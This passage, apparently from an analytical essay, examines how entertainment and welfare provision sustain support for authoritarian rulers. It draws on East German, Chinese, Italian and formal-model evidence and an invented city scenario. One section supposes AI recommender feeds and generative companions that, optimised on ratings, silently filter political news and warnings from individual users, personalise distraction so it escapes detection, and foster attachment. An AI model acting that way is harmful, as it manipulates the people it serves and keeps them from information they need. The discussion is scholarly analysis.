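| Question | Scale | Effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | 1 to 4 | +0.21 |
| Closely attached to East Germany | 1 to 4 | +0.26 |
| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | 1 to 4 | +0.19 |
| Satisfied with the options for leisure | 1 to 5 | +0.40 |
| Attached to West Germany | 1 to 5 | −0.19, not statistically significant |

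Kern and Hainmueller put the increase in support for the regime at between 11 and 15 per cent. They attribute it mainly to escapism, which is the good-mood mechanism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and an evening of Western films made life there more bearable. Answers to the survey question about leisure support this explanation, though the question is narrower than one about satisfaction with life as a whole. The fall in attachment to West Germany is some evidence for another explanation, that news of unemployment and crime put viewers off capitalism, but this evidence is weaker.

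People's behavior points the same way. Those who applied to leave the country could lose their jobs, so an application was a credible sign of discontent. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave.

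The comparison is convincing only if nothing else about Dresden lowered support. The district resembled the others on many social and economic measures, and had voted much like them in 1946. Kern and Hainmueller found similar effects in a 1984 survey, and when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that mostly lacked reception. But people in these places knew that most East Germans could watch West German television, and they complained to the authorities about missing it. Resentment at being left out would produce the same gap between districts as enjoyment of the programmes. In that case, people in Dresden were comparing themselves with people in Leipzig, who could watch, rather than with the West.

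Viewers also seem to have picked up wants from West German advertisements that they could not satisfy for years. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, studied what East Germans bought after reunification in 1990, when Western goods reached the shops. For each extra minute a day that West German television had advertised a type of product in the 1980s, households in areas with reception spent 1.5 per cent more on it than households in areas without. The difference had disappeared by 1998. Viewers were more favourable to the regime on average despite these wants, which counts against the idea that they were content because they had learned to want less.

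The episode also bears on Elster's claim that rulers cannot produce resignation by aiming at it. In 1961, the ruling party's youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west, so the pacifying effect arose against the leadership's wishes, as Elster would expect. By August 1988, however, reports like the one from Weissenberg had persuaded the leadership to allow almost all private satellite dishes. So rulers who notice that something keeps people quiet can deliberately allow more of it.

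West German television did not save the East German government. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, nine months after the survey ended. Even with television, about a third of the respondents had disagreed that those in power acted in line with their views. A small rise in average support is weak evidence of how many people would defend a government in a crisis, or join a protest once others had begun one.

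### China and Italy

*Amusing Ourselves to Loyalty?* (Xia, 2021) used Chinese survey data and a statistical method meant to separate the effect of an interest in entertainment from its causes. A one-standard-deviation increase in interest in entertainment media went with an increase of almost 20 per cent in satisfaction with the regime and a similar increase in hostility to the West. People more interested in entertainment also accepted more of what state media told them.

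Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, tested official articles written in an entertaining style. They first classified about seven million posts by 96 state media and government accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. "Positive energy" posts, such as stories of heroism and social harmony, had grown to about 21 per cent of the total by 2023. They then ran experiments with two groups of about 4,300 and 4,000 people, using serious and lighter articles about the same official campaigns, and articles with no political content.

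In one experiment, people who read nothing rated the government's warmth at about 63. Those who read a serious article about the anti-corruption campaign rated it 0.7 points lower, those who read a lighter version 1.3 points lower, and those who read about a park in spring 0.7 points higher. None of these differences was significant, as each had a margin of error of about 3.4 points. When people could choose what to read, 49 per cent picked a serious article about the campaign against poverty, but only 24 per cent picked a lighter one in its place.

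Zhang and Liu report one change in attitudes. They estimate that average warmth towards the United States would rise from 34 to 41 if an outlet replaced its serious coverage of the Winter Olympics with lighter articles and people read only what they liked. The propaganda was meant to have the opposite effect. But the ranges of uncertainty around the two figures overlap considerably, so this is weak evidence of a backlash.

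In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels, which showed light entertainment and reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first stood for office in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections. It was strongest among the very young and the elderly, who watched the most. People who had watched the channels as children were also less civic-minded as adults and did worse on measures of cognitive skill.

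Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what people watched or read, and for how long. The East Germans and Italians had years of television, while Zhang and Liu's participants read one short article. Entertainment like television was also scarce in East Germany, whereas Chinese phone users already have plenty of amusing articles. Zhang and Liu caution that their results may not apply to short videos, television or films. Their finding therefore counts against a quick improvement in people's feelings towards the government, but not against a slow one.

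Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Kern and Hainmueller think entertainment made life under the regime easier to bear. Xia thinks it makes audiences less sophisticated, so that they believe more propaganda, and the Italian findings about children point in a similar direction. Someone who has become worse at judging political claims may not be distracted, cheerful or grateful, and they have not adapted either, since they have not lost an option. Extra support that comes from better mood should fade when the entertainment stops, whereas support that comes from weaker judgement could last for decades, as it seems to have done in Italy.

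Entertainment can also lead people towards politics. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) cites a study of Russian news sites between 2013 and 2015, in which government-controlled outlets attracted visitors with celebrity gossip and similar pages. Some of these visitors went on to read political coverage, so the gossip led them to pay more attention to politics, but they read the government's version of it.

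### Entertainment that AI makes or selects

Roman emperors put on the same races for everyone, whereas a recommender system can choose different entertainment for each person and a generative model can produce it to order. How this would affect people's approval of a government is mostly conjecture. Zhang and Liu's experiments, published in 2025, used human-written articles that were not personalized. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, from the same year, studied companionship, not support for a government. Talgatova's May 2026 review concludes that researchers still do not definitively understand how controlling information affects public opinion in the long run.

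Personalisation could distract some readers without driving others away. In Zhang and Liu's experiments, lighter articles drove away people who wanted serious news, but a personalised feed can give those people serious articles and everyone else cartoons. Personalised distraction could also be harder to detect. Talgatova lists a sudden increase in light content around politically sensitive dates as a sign that a government is trying to distract people. If each resident of Ana's city saw a favourite comedian on whichever evening that resident was most likely to read about the council, no public surge would appear. Researchers would need the records of individual feeds to find the pattern.

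Entertainment that fits a person's tastes should please them more at first, but they may tire of it and still not want to give it up, as happened to some people using the AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A resident in that position would be less cheerful than the administration hoped, yet would object strongly if anyone switched the feed off. An official who looked only at hours of use would mistake this attachment for contentment.

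AI may make the largest difference to people's standards for comparison. West German television showed East Germans another society because its producers had made it for West Germans. A drama generated for Ana need not include anyone who votes, strikes or complains to a mayor. Two neighbours who watched the same broadcast could discuss it the next day, and one might point out something the other had missed. If each watches a private series, neither can tell the other what that person's series left out. Nobody needs to plan this, since training on ratings could remove storylines that make viewers restless, just as it removed news of the council from Ana's feed.

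Gratitude could weaken, because the Roman crowd could see who had paid for the races, while people may regard a feed as a utility, like water, and thank nobody. An administration could try to prevent this by having the companion mention who provides it. Private entertainment also removes the crowd, which Veyne noticed about the games. Ana can give a show one star, but the other residents will not know, and she will not find out how many of them did the same.

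### When enjoying the games is a fair choice

Entertainment is not always pacification. In *Television, health, and happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann studied the arrival of commercial television in West Germany in the late 1980s. Only a few transmitters had a powerful spare frequency, so only some households could receive a new channel through an ordinary aerial. Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same people from 1987 to 1989. Those who gained a strong signal watched about 1.6 hours more a week, on top of an average of about 20, and did less housework. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with people who did not gain the signal, and there was no sign of damage to their health.

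Chadi and Hoffmann convert this into a gain of 0.18 points for each extra hour a week. That figure is probably too high, because people who received the channel may also have replaced some programmes they already watched with ones they liked better, and so enjoyed their other 20 hours more. This would not change the overall gain of 0.29. People in the reception area were still more satisfied in 1992, though not in 1991, the year of the Gulf War.

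Earlier studies had found that people who watch a lot of television are less happy. Chadi and Hoffmann found the same pattern when they compared different people, but it mostly disappeared when they followed the same people over time, which suggests that unhappy people watch more. Even those who already watched the most became more satisfied when they gained the new channel. Better-educated viewers also benefited, though perhaps less.

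These viewers could vote their government out, read any newspaper and go to a public meeting. Their pleasure did not depend on having lost anything, so people's enjoyment of entertainment does not show that it is compensating them for a loss. Distraction still occurs in democracies. Chadi and Hoffmann note that other researchers have linked television to lower political involvement, and a person may become happier and less politically active for the same reason. If she could have gone to the meeting but preferred to watch a film, that is normally her own business.

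The choice becomes less fair when someone has made the alternative worse. Suppose Ana's old council had still been open, but officials had moved its budget meeting to the night of the cup final and held it in a cold hall on the edge of town. Most residents would watch the football. The officials could truthfully report that people preferred it, but only to a meeting the officials had made less appealing. The East Germans' choice was limited in another way. They watched so much television partly because there was little else to do in the evening.

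Access to bad news matters too. Many people ignore politics most of the time and rely on hearing about it when something goes wrong, which is reasonable as long as the warning reaches them. Someone who watches comedies every night but would hear within a day that officials planned to abolish elections can still change her mind about how to spend her evenings. If the feed that supplies the comedies also filters out the warning, she has lost that ability without choosing to give it up. Even unfiltered access may not be enough on its own, as Chen and Yang found with students in Beijing.

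A resident can rightly enjoy the games, and the administration may count her enjoyment as evidence that they are good. To count it as approval of the closure, the administration would have to show that she would still approve if the games stopped, or if an elected council offered them too. West Germans had both the new channel and their votes, so people don't have to choose between entertainment and voting.

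## Performance legitimacy and the authoritarian welfare bargain

Besides entertainment, a government can offer growth, clinics, pensions and safe streets to people who have no vote. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), distinguishes three sources of a state's legitimacy. Ideological legitimacy comes from values that the state upholds, procedural legitimacy from recognised political processes such as regular competitive elections, and performance legitimacy from the state's capacity to provide public goods. The administration that replaced Ana's elected council has no election to point to, so it has to rely on its hospitals and buses for legitimacy.

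These are all forms of perceived legitimacy. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, the political scientist Elizabeth Perry notes that perceived legitimacy is not the same as approval of a government's programmes. A resident of Ana's city may regard the officials as usurpers but put up with them for the stipend.

That resident has accepted what political scientists call an authoritarian bargain. Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef define it in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (2009) as an implicit arrangement in which citizens give up political influence in exchange for public spending. One of their examples is Mexico, where the ruling party gave organised labour many benefits and the unions supported its restrictions on political freedom.

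### The terms of the bargain

Desai and colleagues model the bargain as a game between a ruler and a typical citizen. The ruler controls a sum of money *R*, hands over part of it, *S*, to *N* citizens, and chooses a policy *x*. Citizens can accept this or rebel. If they rebel and win, which happens with probability *p*, they take all the money and set the policy they like best, which they value at 1. If they lose, they get no money and the ruler's favourite policy, *x*ᵣ. They accept the offer if

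*u*(*S*/*N*) + *v*(*x*) ≥ *p*[*u*(*R*/*N*) + 1] + (1 − *p*)*v*(*x*ᵣ)

where *u* is the value of money to a citizen and *v* the value of a policy. The ruler looks for the cheapest mix of money and influence that satisfies this condition. If rebels become more likely to win, he has to offer more of both. If he becomes richer, he will offer more money, but citizens may gain or lose influence. Rebellion now has a larger prize, which strengthens their position, but money has also become a cheaper way for him to satisfy them.

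The researchers tested the model on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. They used non-tax revenue, which includes profits from state oil companies, as a measure of the money a ruler controls. Governments with more of this revenue spent more on welfare and allowed fewer political rights. Their estimates imply that, other things being equal, doubling non-tax revenue was associated with about 15 per cent more welfare spending but a fall of only about 0.01 on a scale of political rights from 0 to 1. The link with rights was no longer statistically significant when they measured benefits by public-sector wages instead of welfare spending. Unstable regimes spent less on welfare, although the model predicts they would spend more.

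The evidence for a trade-off between money and rights is therefore mixed, and it is much stronger for money than for rights. It also doesn't show that citizens agreed to the trade-off. A ruler with plenty of oil might build hospitals and ignore public opinion simply because oil revenue lets him do both.

### How a bargain can turn into adaptation

If people come to care less about what they gave up, an administration can keep their acceptance with smaller benefits. As an invented example, suppose Ana values a political voice at 10. Challenging the administration would certainly succeed, but she would lose her benefits and spend time and effort that she values at 4. Before counting the lost benefits, she would gain 10 − 4 = 6, so benefits worth 6 are just enough to keep her from challenging. If the value she places on a voice later fades to 5, she would gain only 1, and benefits worth 1 are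 enough. If it fades to 4, she would gain nothing, and the administration doesn't need to give her any benefits.

Desai and colleagues hold people's wishes fixed and do not discuss this change, but the arithmetic suggests a way to detect it. When benefits fall, support falls under a bargain but persists under adaptation. If the administration cut benefits from 6 to 3, Ana would have reason to challenge it if she valued a voice at 10, but not if she valued it at 5.

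Ana might also settle for less because she has become frightened or lost hope. In the table, the gain from a challenge is the value of having a voice times the chance of success, minus what the challenger loses by making it.

| | Value of a voice | Chance of success | Cost of a challenge | Benefits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bargain | 10 | 100% | 4 | 6 |
| Ana has adapted | 5 | 100% | 4 | 1 |
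| Ana has lost hope | 10 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Ana is afraid | 10 | 100% | 9 | 1 |

In the last three cases, Ana would stay quiet after the same cut in benefits, but only in the second does she want a voice less than she used to. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they want and make it safe to answer.

A fall in support is ambiguous too. Marta, who decided while the council was open that appointed officials would do better, never struck a bargain. She judges the officials by their results, so she would rate them lower if the hospitals got worse. Even someone who has adapted may be furious about a smaller stipend. It therefore helps to know what people ask for when benefits fall. Someone who had traded away her say in government has a reason to demand it back, whereas someone who has adapted may only want the money.

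### Satisfaction with government in China

China has provided much of the evidence on performance legitimacy. Cunningham, Saich and Turiel (2020), in *Understanding CCP Resilience*, report on eight rounds of surveys that Harvard's Ash Center designed and a Chinese polling company carried out between 2003 and 2016. Interviewers spoke face to face with more than 31,000 people, who rated their satisfaction with each level of government on a four-point scale. These are the percentages who were fairly or very satisfied:

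| | 2003 | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 86.1 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Township government | 43.6 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

People seem to have responded to real improvements. The share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 per cent in 2005 to 82.8 per cent in 2011. Between 2003 and 2016, satisfaction with township governments rose by 0.76 points among rural people with below-median incomes, compared with 0.42 points among those with higher incomes. Much of the extra gain among poorer and inland residents disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues controlled for local spending on services, roads and the urban-rural income gap.

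People also rated officials lower when things went badly. The share who thought local officials were generally clean fell from 42.7 per cent in 2009 to 35.4 per cent in 2011, a year of prominent scandals. It had risen to 65.3 per cent in 2016, after Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption. People who had resigned themselves to their officials would be unlikely to change their opinions so much.

The team did find one kind of adaptation, to air pollution. In 2016 they matched people's answers with pollution readings for the same place and day. People judged the air fairly accurately, but their life satisfaction depended more on how it compared with the local average than on how dirty it was. Despite this hedonic adaptation, those who thought their air was bad still held their local government responsible and rated its handling of the environment lower.

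The central government's ratings are harder to interpret because they moved so little. Support may have been steady, or people may have thought it unwise to criticise the country's leaders to a survey interviewer. The sample also had gaps. In *Long term survey reveals Chinese satisfaction* (2020), Turiel says that a representative sample is always difficult to obtain in China and that the survey did not include migrants.

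### Correcting for fear

The more repressive a regime is, the less its citizens' public praise reveals, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) show with a formal model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma*. List experiments try to get around preference falsification by letting people disagree without saying so directly. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the groups' averages were 1.4 and 2.1, the difference of 0.7 would imply that 70 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody could tell which individuals did.

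Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys*, used this method in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. They balanced the samples by age, gender, income and province, and asked the same questions directly as well.

| Statement | Agreement when asked directly | Agreement in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
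| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent agreed that fear of the consequences would keep them from protesting. When the researchers asked directly in June, 64 per cent of respondents said they would not protest, and only 8 per cent of those, about 5 per cent of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason.

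Carter and colleagues treat even the lower support figures as upper limits, because people may still have worried about online surveillance. Nicholson and Huang found less concealment when they surveyed 1,602 people online in the spring of 2018 for *Making the List* (2022). Asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, compared with 76.7 per cent in a list experiment. For local government, the gap was only about 5 points. This supports the suspicion that fear or politeness inflates the central government's ratings more than local ones. People who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression were especially likely to overstate their trust in the central government.

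The same study shows how trust can coexist with disagreement. China had just removed the limit on how many terms its president could serve. Of those who took a side when asked directly, 59.6 per cent supported the change, but the list experiment put support among the same people at about 37 per cent. It gave no sign of the majority support that the direct question suggested, though the margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could have been above half.

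List experiments can reduce the effect of fear, but they cannot show why the remaining supporters approve. The 65 to 70 per cent who privately supported Xi may include people like Marta, people who would stop supporting him if their incomes fell, and people who have stopped imagining another system. All of them could honestly include the statement about supporting Xi when counting the statements they agree with.

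### When growth slows

An economic slowdown comes closer to testing the difference between a bargain and adaptation. The sociologist Martin Whyte, the economist Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky, a master's student, compared surveys from 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2023. The BBC's *Xi Jinping is worried about the economy* (2024) gives some of their results:

| Share of respondents | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
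| Family's economic situation had improved over five years | 76.5% | 38.8% |
| Expected it to improve over the next five years | 73% | About 47% |
| Believed that effort is always rewarded | More than 60% | 28.3% |

The abstract of their study, *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, also reports that people had become more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunities instead of on a lack of merit. Whyte and his co-authors think the slowdown has begun to undermine the legitimacy the Communist Party built through growth, though they do not see an imminent threat to political stability.

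These figures show that people noticed when their side of the bargain got worse. They don't show how much support the party lost, because they concern the economy and fairness, not approval of the government. The researchers had also switched from in-person interviews to online surveys, where people may be franker. More recently, *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* (Dong, Kafura and colleagues, 2025) reported broad confidence in a survey from April to June 2025, despite a property slump and weak consumer spending. To apply the test properly, researchers would need to run the same list experiment before and after a downturn, and ask people whose incomes had fallen whether they now wanted more say.

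Protesters' demands are partial evidence of whether people in China have stopped wanting a vote. The China Dissent Monitor, which records protests in the streets and online, counted 18 per cent more in the second quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. According to the BBC, at least three in four arose from economic grievances, such as low wages, land seizures and unfinished homes. This is equally consistent with protesters who want the benefits back and have stopped wanting a vote, and with protesters who want a vote but know that it is safer to demand unpaid wages.

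People in China express a wish for political change more often in private. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), Rory Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang, who combined 62 interviews with an online survey that gave people some protection when answering sensitive questions. About 42 per cent opposed the authoritarian system, and about half of them also rejected multi-party democracy. A person can therefore oppose a government without wanting the political say that it took away. Truex warns that online samples like this one tend to include too many young, urban and educated people.

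Governments can also protect their support in a slowdown by changing what counts as a good result. China's leaders now use the slogan "high-quality development" to admit difficulties while asking people to judge the economy by more than its growth. For *Reframing Economic Metrics* (2025), Li and Gandhi showed a random group of people a real official message about high-quality development. These people then judged the economy less by growth and more by a vague idea of quality, and became more confident in it even though they recognised that it was slowing. If support survives a downturn for this reason, people have adapted their standard for performance, but they may want a political voice as much as ever.

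### Is it reasonable to judge rulers by results?

Someone could judge a government the way patients judge a surgeon, by results rather than by whether it was elected. Clean water, honest courts and work matter a great deal to people who lack them, and one vote among millions rarely changes who is in power. A citizen who has lived through a famine or a civil war may fully understand her choice when she prefers competent officials to a vote.

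The Chinese evidence supports part of this defence. People noticed whether they had insurance and whether officials were corrupt, and changed their ratings accordingly. In Carter and colleagues' list experiments, college-educated people were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the regime than people who had completed early middle school, so ignorance alone doesn't explain support. The researchers suggest that schools may have taught their pupils to approve, or that educated people may have done well in the job market.

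Truex reports that the people in Jee and Zhang's study who rejected both the present system and multi-party democracy tended to have high status that depended on the state, and worried about losing it under a democracy. Their preference was a knowing one, and self-interest explains it better than resignation does. This doesn't settle whether it could justify denying a vote to people with less to lose.

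However, a patient can usually get a second opinion and change surgeons. People who live under one system may be able to judge whether their lives have improved, but not whether another system would have improved them more. The villager who got medical insurance can compare 2011 with 2005, but not with what 2011 would have been like under an elected government. Someone who can think of very few other systems can easily agree with Carter and colleagues' statement that China's system is better than any other "I can think of."

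Even comparisons with the past depend on accurate news. In *Political Fact Checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, Xiang and Neo report an experiment with 2,236 people in China, which found that spreading false but flattering claims about the economy and air pollution benefited the regime. People can check some claims by looking out of the window, as the pollution study shows, but national growth figures are much harder to check.

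A ruler may not need to stop everyone from making comparisons. In *Segment and Rule*, Heo and Zerbini (2024) use a formal model to argue that a ruler can do better with a firewall that some citizens can get past than with a perfect one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the government is competent. Half the citizens are moderates, who will comply if that chance is at least 50 per cent. The other half are opponents, who will comply only if it is at least 80 per cent. Foreign news reveals whether the government is competent, and state media provide no useful information.

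| Who reads foreign news | Moderates who comply | Opponents who comply | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Everybody | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only opponents | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The figures are averages over many such governments, of which 60 per cent are competent. The ruler does best when only opponents read foreign news. Opponents would never believe state media, but a good report from a source they trust may win them over. Moderates comply without reading foreign news, so reading it can only make them less willing to. A firewall that takes a little effort to get past can separate the two groups if opponents are keener than moderates to read foreign news.

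Heo and Zerbini show that this works only under certain conditions, and their model does not measure what any government does. But their result matters for interpreting approval. In the last row of the table, the ruler's most dependable supporters are the people who have compared least. Even if some supporters were well informed, that would not show that the others had made the same comparison.

The objection implies that people's present approval is weak evidence of which system they would choose if they were informed. It leaves open whether they would choose elections. Giving people a real choice can be informative, at least on a small scale. In China, some villagers judged officials partly by how they got the job. Truex cites research by Melanie Manion, who found that village elections there increased trust in the lowest levels of government, but only when they gave villagers a meaningful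 choice.

### Provision without people's labour or taxes

Most authoritarian rulers need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This gives citizens some bargaining power even without a vote, because they can strike or refuse to pay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on them for these things. If AI systems do most of the work and produce most of the revenue, that dependence weakens, even if no AI system sets out to take power.

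Suppose Ana still values a voice at 10 and a challenge still costs her 4, but her main way to challenge the administration is a strike. While the city needs its workers, the strike is certain to succeed, and the administration has to give her benefits worth 6. If AI can do enough of the work to reduce the strike's chance of success to 50 per cent, benefits worth 1 are enough. At 40 per cent, she would gain nothing from a strike, and the administration owes her nothing under the bargain. Ana wants a voice as much as before, so her preferences haven't adapted, but the administration no longer has a reason to give her benefits in return for her acceptance.

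AI could make the administration richer at the same time. In Desai and colleagues' model, a richer ruler hands out more money, while a ruler who is safer from rebellion hands out less money and allows less influence. Residents' incomes could therefore rise or fall, but their influence would probably fall, since greater safety reduces it and, in the data from 1975 to 1999, greater non-tax revenue was associated with slightly fewer rights. Officials might still pay generous stipends out of kindness or pride, but the bargain would not require them to.

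Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. Desai and colleagues note that oil-funded welfare has given Middle Eastern rulers considerable freedom from pressure to liberalise. The comparison is imperfect because an oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and because its income falls with the oil price. Economic crises have often preceded changes of regime because they leave rulers unable to pay for support. An AI-run economy that grew every year would have no such crises. Benefits would never fall, so nobody could learn from residents' reaction to a cut whether they had traded their say in government for benefits or had stopped wanting one.

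An AI dividend, paid to everyone from the profits of AI or from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, could replace lost wages. Its effect on political voice would depend on its terms. Suppose Ana would gain 6 by challenging the administration, but officials can then withdraw her benefits, which are also worth 6. She would gain nothing overall, so the benefits buy her acceptance. If the law guarantees her the same payment whatever she says or does, she risks nothing by challenging the administration and would gain the full 6. The payment might even fund the time she spends organising.

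A guarantee is only as strong as the institutions that enforce it. If the administration appoints the judges and can rewrite the law, it can withdraw Ana's dividend just as it could a stipend. Residents would have more control if they could elect and remove the fund's trustees, but that would not give them a vote on policing or schools. A secure income also does not prevent adaptation. Ana could receive an unconditional dividend for life, never fear losing it, and still stop wanting the council because it has been closed for so long.
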